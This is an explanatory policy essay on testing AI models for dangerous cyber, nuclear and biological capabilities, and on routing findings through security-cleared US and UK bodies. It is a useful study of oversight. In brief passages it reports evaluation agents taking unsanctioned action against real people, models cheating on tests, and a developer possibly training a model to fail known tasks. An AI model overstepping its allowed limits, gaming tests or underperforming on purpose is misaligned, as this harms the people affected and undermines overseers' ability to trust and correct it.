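# Combining capability duties for all AI models with security-cleared oversight for defence

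## Capability tests, purpose exemptions and classified information

In AI governance, a hybrid design tests AI models for dangerous abilities whoever the customer is, and routes the sensitive findings through people and bodies cleared to see classified information. Such proposals respond to a gap in regulation, since many AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, exempt military and national-security uses. Yet those uses often rely on the same models that companies and the public buy. A model that can break into a well-defended network has that ability whoever buys it, even if safeguards keep most customers from using it.

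### What a capability test measures

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of work. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and fits into many downstream products, regardless of how its developer puts it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A billion is small by the standards of 2026, so the guideline covers a great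 many models. Training computation is also a rough guide at best to what a model can do.

A capability assessment tests what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or aiding weapons work, regardless of the purpose its developer sells it for. Cyber capability is a good example because it is fairly easy to check whether a model got into a machine.

The simplest cyber tests are isolated puzzles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, has a suite of 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In each task, the model has to get past some protection to reach a hidden piece of text. The advanced tasks involve taking compiled programs apart, attacking cryptography, unpacking disguised malware and writing exploits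 (working code that takes advantage of a flaw). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and 99% on the practitioner tasks below them. Once a model scores 99% on a set of tasks, testers can no longer use that set to distinguish a good model from a better one, so they have to keep building harder tasks.

The next step up is a cyber range, which AISI describes as a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities that a model has to work through in sequence, from first access to final goal, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from the institute's hardest range so far, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke through in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test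 in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, so an assessment can go out of date within months.

Neither kind of test directly measures real-world danger. AISI has cautioned that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm, so a pass on those showed what a model could do to a network that nobody was watching. Some testers get closer to reality by using real software and hardware, as the security firm Irregular does in its FrontierCyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" set.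 The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which is a reason not to treat the difficulty labels as a precise scale.

Testers usually turn some safeguards off. A model on public sale may refuse to write an exploit, so a test of that version would measure its refusals as well as its skill. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its Zero Energy results do not reflect how the models perform with their cyber safeguards on. Turning safeguards off also carries risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation, which had open internet access and some filters off, had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

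### From a score to a threshold

A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which extra duties or safeguards begin. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows one in use. Under the company's own safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no human intervention, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits, of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)
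- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets.

That definition includes no score, so OpenAI had to use test results to argue whether GPT-6 Astra met it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the host machine once someone opened a web page, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

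OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it required judgement. The expert work that the company describes covers one browser and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" systems, so someone had to decide that this work was good enough evidence that the condition was met.

As a result, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and trained it to refuse more harmful requests (91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol). It also added monitoring that can stop a task midway and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether its own model had crossed it and chose how to respond. Much of the debate over hybrid designs is about which of these tasks someone else should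 do.

### Why exemptions by purpose fit these models badly

A purpose-based exemption frees an AI system from a law because of its use, here military or national security. One sensible reason for such an exemption is that a duty to document and disclose how a product works does little harm when the product scores loan applications, but for a missile-warning system it would create documents for foreign spies to target. Another is that defence ministries have their own lawyers, inspectors and parliamentary committees, and a civilian regulator may know little about their work.

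Purpose exemptions are hard to apply to general-purpose models because an exemption attaches to a use, and these models have no particular use. European law already separates models from systems. A Commission consultation text hosted by Open Future (2025) quotes recital 97 of the AI Act, under which the notion of a general-purpose model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". A system is the finished product, such as a fraud detector with a screen and a log-in. The model is the trained component inside it, and the same model can be used in thousands of systems.

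A hypothetical developer sells a model, Tern, to a bank and a defence ministry. The bank uses it to answer customers' letters and look for flaws in its payment software. The ministry uses it to sort intelligence reports and look for flaws in its own networks, and perhaps in those of others. Both customers use the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. If Tern can find an unknown flaw in a payment server, it can also find one in a military server, whichever customer is using it.

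A law might require testing but exempt military use. On a narrow reading, only the ministry's system is exempt, so the sale to the bank triggers the test and the ministry gets a tested model as a by-product. But if the developer sells to the ministry first, or only to the ministry, nobody has to test Tern at that point. If a thief then copies the weights, or the developer later offers them to the bank, Tern's abilities are already in circulation without having been assessed. On a broad reading, the exemption covers any model with a military customer. This is worse, because a developer could escape the duties that come with selling to the bank by signing one defence contract.

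Deleting the exemption causes a different problem. Suppose a civilian tester finds that Tern can reliably break into a certain make of router, and the ministry's bases use that router. A public report would alert the ministry's enemies as well as the bank. The finding has to reach the people who can fix the routers and no one else, and a civilian regulator may have no lawful way to handle it.

The example has limits, because the ministry might retrain Tern on secret data or connect it to weapons, and the result would differ from what the tester saw. Whether a targeting system complies with the laws of war depends on how it is used, which no capability test of the underlying model can determine. So the case against purpose-based exemptions is strong for models but much weaker for systems.

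Defence and civilian customers could plausibly use the same AI models. The US government's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) defines a "covered frontier model" as one that the Director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, finds to have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The order also directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as community banks, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

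### How classified information works

Most governments classify their secrets by level. The American rules serve as an example here because several of the hybrid proposals are American. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets those rules, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, publishes it. ISOO's director confirmed in August 2026 that the order still applies, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

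The order sets three classification levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only certain officials can make the initial decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. These include the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction, so many results from a capability assessment could plausibly qualify. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, governs much of the information about nuclear weapons.

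To be classified, information must also belong to the US government, come from work by or for it, or be under its control. This matters a lot for AI because, on a plain reading, officials cannot classify the results of a developer's tests of its own model on its own computers, however alarming they are. If a government contractor makes the same discovery and thinks it needs classifying, the contractor must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

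The order also has rules against over-classification, which means keeping information secret, or at a higher level of secrecy, without a sufficient security reason. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must not do so, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. Officials may not classify information to hide embarrassment or administrative error, or to restrain competition. Secrecy normally lapses after ten years unless an official sets another date. However, officials may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive. A table of test scores could be such a collection.

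Access to classified information requires a favourable decision on the person's eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The eligibility decision is commonly called a clearance, but the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance alone does not grant access to any classified material. Someone eligible for Top Secret material may also see Secret and Confidential material, but at every level, according to CDSE's *Receive and Maintain Your National Security Eligibility*, a government training brochure, people get only what they need for their job. Under Executive Order 13526, the executive branch decides who needs to know what. An interested scientist cannot simply apply, because a clearance requires US citizenship, a job that needs access and a government agency as sponsor, according to a guide to vetting from RAND,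 a US research organisation. An AI developer with staff from many countries will therefore have engineers who cannot qualify, even though they understand its model better than anyone.

Agencies may label intelligence "sensitive compartmented information" if it concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes. They must store and process information with this label in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, which lower-grade secrets do not need. *Federal Real Property* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes SCIFs that range from a single office or laboratory to a whole building, including some on ships and aircraft. An accrediting official has to inspect each one and certify that it meets the security standards. If a test question for Tern contained this sort of intelligence, the computers running Tern would also have to be inside a SCIF.

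A classified annex is a secret part attached to a report or directive whose main text can be made public. Executive Order 13526 calls it a classified addendum. If the secret material is a small portion of the document, the order requires either an addendum, whenever practicable, or a version fit for wider circulation. For Tern, the main text might state that the model crossed a cyber threshold and that its developer has restricted access. The annex would name the router and explain the attack.

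### Four questions and four designs

Four questions are enough to describe a hybrid design and compare it with another.

- Which models does it test? It might cover every model above some level of training computation, or only those that developers volunteer. A Tern sold solely to the ministry is the hard case.
- Who runs the tests and sets the threshold? One body can do both, as OpenAI did with Astra, or a tester can work to a threshold that a legislature or an intelligence agency wrote.
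- Who sees the result? AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, told everyone when they found that the model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Had they put the finding in a classified annex, only cleared people with a need to know could have read it, and the developer's own staff might not have been among them.
- What follows from the result? Possible answers run from nothing at all, through advice and delay, to a ban on sale. The answer may also differ for the bank and the ministry.

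In the first of the four designs, a civilian testing centre such as CAISI takes the lead and security agencies add classified tests. In the second, a security agency has the central role, as the NSA does under Executive Order 14409. In the third, a legislature places a duty on every developer of a sufficiently capable model and adds a protected channel for sensitive findings. The AI Act already imposes a similar duty by requiring developers to notify the Commission of models with "systemic risk". In the fourth, defence ministries take the thresholds that civilian bodies and companies use and apply them to their own models.

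## A civilian testing centre leads and security agencies add classified tests

When a civilian body leads, the developer of a model deals mainly with one testing centre that does no spying and buys no weapons. The centre runs the tests that don't need classified information. Security agencies run the tests that do, and send the results to the centre. The US government set out this arrangement in detail in October 2024, and CAISI still works in much the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute also sits in a civilian department and works with defence and intelligence bodies.

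### Why put civilians in charge

To find out the worst that Tern can do, a tester needs a copy with its safeguards off, preferably before the model's public release. That copy is among the most sensitive things a developer owns, so it matters who receives it. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. If its testers found that Tern could get through a certain make of router, they would have a reason to warn the manufacturer but also a reason to keep quiet and use the flaw. Civilian testers, such as those at CAISI, would only have a reason to warn the manufacturer. CAISI is also not a regulator, so a developer can show it a bad result without giving evidence to an agency that might fine it.

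There is some evidence that developers trust CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily made testing agreements with it in August 2024, MeriTalk reports, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did the same in May 2026. But this is weak evidence for a civilian lead in particular, because companies that hope to sell to the government have other reasons to cooperate, and Anthropic also let nuclear-weapons officials probe its models for a year.

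Convenience is another argument for a lead body, and possibly a better one. Without one, the developer might have to deal with the NSA about hacking, the Energy Department about nuclear weapons and the Department of Homeland Security about nerve agents, each with its own contract and its own idea of what counts as dangerous. A lead body lets the developer negotiate once and avoid contradictory requests from several agencies the week before a release. It also gives officials who are worried about a model a clear place to raise their concerns.

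Civilian leadership also helps the science of AI testing, which badly needs better measurement. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose main business is measurement. Models sometimes cheat on tests, and CAISI's researchers have written publicly about the problem. According to NIST, CAISI is also taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much a model helps someone do a task compared with working without it. In another report, NIST argues that testers should state the statistical model behind their analysis. Any statistician can read such documents and point out a mistake, but only those with a clearance and a need to know can do the same for a classified test.

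Civilian testers can also publish more of what they find. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later evaluated GLM-5.2, also from China. It did not need the developers' permission because both are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the two models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests how much time officials have between a classified warning about a closed model and the public release of a downloadable model with similar cyber abilities. A civilian lead makes publication easier but does not guarantee it, because a government can stop publishing such results at any time.

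### National Security Memorandum 25

President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. It had a public text and a classified annex on matters such as adversaries' use of AI. The White House rescinded and replaced it in June 2026. NSM-25 is still worth examining because section 3.3 assigned nearly every step of a civilian-led hybrid design to a named agency, usually with a deadline.

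Paragraph 3.3(c) made CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main point of contact for developers. It also put the institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing of models before their release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the ability of systems to act autonomously, as well as privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. The paragraph expressly assigned only one subject, nuclear risk, to another body.

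Within 180 days, CAISI had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It would look at whether each model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the building of other models with these abilities.

The results, with any suggested fixes, would go to the President's national security adviser, to other agencies as appropriate and to the developer.

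The NSA was to add tests that CAISI could not run in the open. It had 120 days to develop, through its AI Security Center, the ability to perform "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far a model could help with cyberattacks. The memorandum required this capability but did not set a number of models to test. CAISI might have given Tern puzzles and simulated networks like those that Britain's institute uses. The NSA could have tested Tern on a replica of a foreign military network, or checked whether it rediscovered flaws that only the agency knew about.

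Testing models for nuclear risks went to the Energy Department, mainly to its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department had to "seek to develop" its testing capability within 120 days, a slightly softer wording. It would need facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data (the legal term for secrets about nuclear weapons and the material for them). It would also need automated tests, an interface for red-teaming (in which experts pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model), and the technical and legal means to move a company's model into a secure building.

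The Energy Department then had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of the model reaching the NNSA "at an appropriate classification level". Its testers would try the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training that might make it more capable). Testing after fine-tuning makes sense because a thief could fine-tune stolen weights too.

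The 30-day period started only when the model was in the right secure setting, so weeks of contract talks and computer set-up would not have counted. After finishing a test, an agency had another 30 days to share the results with CAISI. CAISI might therefore have waited 60 days from the model's arrival to learn what the nuclear experts had found, and the developer could have released the model in the meantime.

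NSM-25's plan was also less civilian-led for nuclear risk than for any other risk. The Energy Department led the nuclear work and reported on it to the President every year. It is hard to say whether this counts as a security agency taking over, because the department is civilian but owns weapons laboratories. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, called the department unique among federal agencies in how it merges science with national security.

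The plan for classified tests was much vaguer for chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI had 210 days to write a roadmap, in consultation with the Defense Department, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. In the roadmap, the agencies had to consider how to stop anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. This is difficult because a laboratory that asks a model for a nerve-agent recipe and then checks whether the recipe works looks, from outside, much like one making nerve agent.

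Under paragraph 3.3(e)(iv) of NSM-25, if CAISI or any other agency decided that someone could use a model to harm public safety significantly, CAISI would be the main channel through which the government told the developer and recommended fixes. Suppose the NSA had found the router attack. Most of Tern's engineers would have no clearance, so CAISI would have been largely responsible for turning the finding into advice that they could lawfully read and still use, and it would have needed cleared staff to do this. The memorandum required agencies to share results with CAISI only as far as the rules on protected information allowed, and it did not settle how much detail those staff could pass on.

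Section 3.3 came closest to setting a capability threshold with the phrase "harm public safety significantly", which left much to judgement. Even a model well past that threshold would have led only to a conversation and recommendations. The scheme depended on developers volunteering their models, and nothing in section 3.3 let the government delay a release.

The earliest deadline in section 3.3 fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Donald Trump took office, so the officials who designed the scheme never had to meet any of its deadlines.

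### What paragraph 3.3(d) left out

The most important part of the section for defence is paragraph 3.3(d), which limited the civilian lead. Every agency remained free to run its own tests on AI systems it might buy, including before public release. CAISI was also not responsible for evaluating AI systems for potential national-security use by the US government, which was left to whichever agency was considering the use.

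This may do little harm for a model with both civilian and defence customers. If Tern's developer volunteers it for testing before a public release, CAISI can still check whether it finds flaws in payment servers, even though the Defense Department plans to buy it. CAISI has no say in whether Tern is good enough to sort intelligence reports, but that question is about a system and its use, where the case for exempting defence is strongest.

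The harder case is a Tern that the developer builds only for the Defense Department. CAISI's testing comes before public release, and this model would have none. The only evaluation planned is the kind that 3.3(d) took away from CAISI. The department, which wants to use the model, would decide what to test and whether the results were acceptable. In effect, 3.3(d) brought back part of the purpose-based exemption that a hybrid design is supposed to avoid.

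A defender of the paragraph could give good reasons for the Defense Department to run the tests, but they don't explain why nobody from CAISI should look at the results. One reason is that CAISI depends on the department's help. The NSA is part of the department, and it might have been much less willing to run classified tests for a civilian centre that could then judge the department's own purchases. Military users also know what harm an error would do them and hold the secret data needed for a realistic trial.

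On one reading, CAISI would have seen the results of the Defense Department's tests of its own purchases. The rule on sharing results within 30 days applied to "all agencies that conduct or fund safety testing and evaluations of AI systems", which sounds broad enough to include those tests. But the rule came in a paragraph about classified tests for cyber, nuclear and radiological risks, so the department could have argued that it did not apply to procurement tests.

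CAISI now helps with some government purchases outside defence. NIST lists an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. Under it, CAISI supports the evaluation of models for USAi, a service that offers AI tools to federal agencies. So a measurement body is well able to test models for the government as a customer, and 3.3(d) reflected a decision about who should judge national-security uses.

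### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI nevertheless stayed inside NIST and remained industry's main point of contact in government. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, and work with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

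The changes were mostly in what CAISI looks for. Its new mission emphasises "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list no longer includes discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression or autonomy, although "such as" leaves room for autonomy. CAISI also gained the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them and following the international competition in AI.

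CAISI is also supposed to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Arguing for American companies makes it harder for CAISI to look impartial when it reports on how Chinese models compare with American ones. This doesn't make its scores wrong, but it weakens the claim that a civilian tester has no interest in the result.

The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

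Two administrations with very different views of AI regulation kept the same basic division of labour, which is decent evidence that it suits the people who have to work with it. But a Commerce Secretary can still rewrite the arrangement with an announcement. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would give the centre a firmer legal basis by requiring the Commerce Secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST no later than 60 days after enactment.

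### The 2026 agreements and the TRAINS Taskforce

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, shows how much of the 2024 plan had been carried out. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI policy. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

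By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, that is about two a month, much faster than the NSM-25 target of two models in 180 days. The figures are not quite comparable, because several evaluations may have covered the same model and some took place after release. NIST did not break the total down by subject or explain what developers changed as a result.

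NIST announced that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", so the legal route exists, but it did not give a number of classified tests. CAISI's mission includes leading unclassified tests. For classified tests, it relies on colleagues elsewhere in government, who give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce and may take part in evaluations.

TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) is a group formed on 20 November 2024, less than a month after NSM-25. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes its membership and work. The founding members were the Defense Department (including its chief AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop test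 methods and assess risks together, and run red-teaming exercises, on subjects from nuclear security to "conventional military capabilities".

CAISI, the civilian centre, chairs the taskforce, so it can lead discussions of military capabilities even though NSM-25 kept it out of judging military purchases. Through the taskforce, a chemist at a national laboratory can tell CAISI that its test questions are too easy, perhaps without revealing the hard ones. But CAISI can't order the NSA to test anything. If a member agency is busy or would rather keep a finding to itself, CAISI has to rely mostly on persuasion.

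### How a secret finding can become an ordinary safeguard

The best-documented example of classified testing leading to an unclassified safeguard concerns nuclear weapons. A company that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear bomb needs people who know the correct answers to grade the model's responses, but the law forbids those people to share what they know.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the NNSA for help in 2024. For a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment. Anthropic, the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories then built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

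The NNSA drew on the red-teaming to write a list of indicators that a conversation might be dangerous. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they turned it into a working classifier without needing the classified reasons behind each item.

Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations to test the classifier, so it used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

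In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Because there were no false alarms, every error was a missed dangerous prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and mislabelled 3.8% of all prompts, so dangerous prompts made up about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2). That leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of labelling all 80 correctly.

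That uncertainty matters because far fewer than 73% of real conversations are dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 people discuss nuclear topics with Claude and ten of them intend harm. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms alongside nine or ten correct ones. Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of live conversations. When the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing Claude with dangerous prompts and did not know the classifier was running.

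So the method works at least tolerably well, and it gets around the clearance problem without the NNSA sharing its secrets or Anthropic sharing its users' data. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a classifier is a safeguard, not a capability assessment, and Anthropic's account doesn't report how much Claude could help a bomb-maker. The company also can't easily tell whether the NNSA left something important off the list, because the full reasons for the list remain secret.

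This case is also doubtful evidence for a civilian lead. Anthropic's account names the NNSA and the national laboratories as its partners and does not mention CAISI. The partnership was already under way when Biden issued NSM-25. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partnership had spent over a year looking for safe ways to use Claude in top secret settings, so the government was both a customer and a tester. A developer and a security agency managed all this directly. A civilian centre might have added a way to repeat the arrangement, so that the next developer didn't have to find the right office in the Energy Department and start again.

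The approach may not work as well for cyberattacks. A list of nuclear indicators can be fairly broad, because everyone knows that bomb designs are sensitive. If the NSA gave Tern's developer an indicator naming one make of router, anyone who saw the list would know where to look for a flaw. The agency could broaden the indicator to cover all attacks on network equipment, but the classifier would then flag a lot of the legitimate security work that the bank bought Tern to do. For a software flaw, the better safeguard is often to tell the manufacturer and get it fixed.

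### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI, like CAISI, began as an AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The UK government announced AISI's new name on 14 February, making national security and crime the institute's focus and adding a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament says AISI's partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's science organisation), the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community". It also names the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* adds that AISI's scientists work closely with the defence laboratory to assess "dual-use scientific capabilities", such as knowledge that could help with either medicine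 or weapons.

The institute seems to have more standing in government than its place in a science department might suggest. In October 2026 it joined the National Cyber Security Centre and two departments in issuing the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A month later its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

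In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. They say its main weakness is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. AISI is not asking for such a power. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute its expertise to shared standards, drawing on work with partners such as CAISI.

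AISI's access to models before release can depend on the US government as well as on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). About two weeks later the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Had the request stood and the companies complied, AISI would have had to wait until the models were released to test them. CAISI is less exposed to this problem because the big developers it has agreements with are American.

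## A security agency sets the threshold and keeps the benchmark classified

NSM-25 had the NSA run classified cyber tests and report to a civilian centre. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the NSA the central role, and civilian scientists at NIST only advise on the design of the classified test.

### The case for an intelligence agency

The NSA breaks into real networks, so it knows which defences stop a skilled attacker. A civilian tester can build a simulated company network and see whether Tern gets through, but has to guess how closely it resembles the networks a foreign intelligence service would face. The NSA also knows something about what those services can already do, which matters for setting a threshold. If Tern finds flaws that a rival state has exploited for years, releasing it changes less than if it can enter systems that nobody could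 enter before. A tester without access to intelligence can't easily tell these cases apart.

The agency also has the staff to test top models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Axios journalist VandeHei (2026) calls it the only federal agency with the skills and people to red-team them. That seems too strong, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it is plausible for tests that use secret attack methods.

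One of two arguments for keeping the benchmark secret is that a realistic cyber test partly serves as instructions for an attack. To find out whether Tern can break into a certain make of router, testers need a router with a flaw and a way to recognise a successful attack. If the flaw is real and unfixed, publishing the task reveals it to everyone.

The other argument is that developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. A developer that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could also train its model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

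Only the first argument requires an intelligence agency, because a civilian tester can deal with contamination nearly as well by keeping its questions private without classifying them. Neither argument justifies hiding the threshold. Exam boards publish a syllabus while keeping the questions secret, and OpenAI published its definition of "Critical" without telling attackers anything useful. If, as a defender of the NSA could argue, a precise pass mark would let developers stop just short of it, the agency could publish a rough description instead.

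A security agency can also act faster. If the testers and the decision-maker work in the same cleared agency, there is no 60-day wait like the one NSM-25 allowed, and nobody has to rewrite a finding for uncleared readers before someone can act on it. Speed matters when a new model can do things that its predecessor from a few months earlier could not.

But the NSA has a conflict of interest, since it might prefer to keep the router flaw for its own use. The order partly addresses this. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute the fixes. The NSA could send the router flaw there, but the order does not require it to. The clearinghouse may also be short of money. The Congressional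 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had made no specific funding request for it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the May draft

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did the most to prompt the order. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Mythos could find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could fix them. Anthropic had not intended to build a hacking tool. When it discovered what the model could do, it delayed publication and shared a preview with 150 key players in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals and foreign states found them.

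That improvised release already had the main parts of the later order. Anthropic chose to delay because of evidence of strong cyber ability, and it chose a group to get early access so that they could fix things. But nothing obliged the next developer to do the same.

The administration was already changing its approach to AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called CAISI's May agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the worry, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

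Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order in May. He called off the signing hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Washington Technology also reports that industry had complained of overregulation.

The biggest known change before June cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition to the earlier text, called this "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. Whether he was right depends on how long a developer already holds a finished model before release. If it normally spends a month on final checks and launch preparations, the government can test during that month without delaying the release. With a 90-day period, the same developer would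 have had to wait two more months. However, the cut leaves testers only 30 days to set up the model, test it and consult several other offices.

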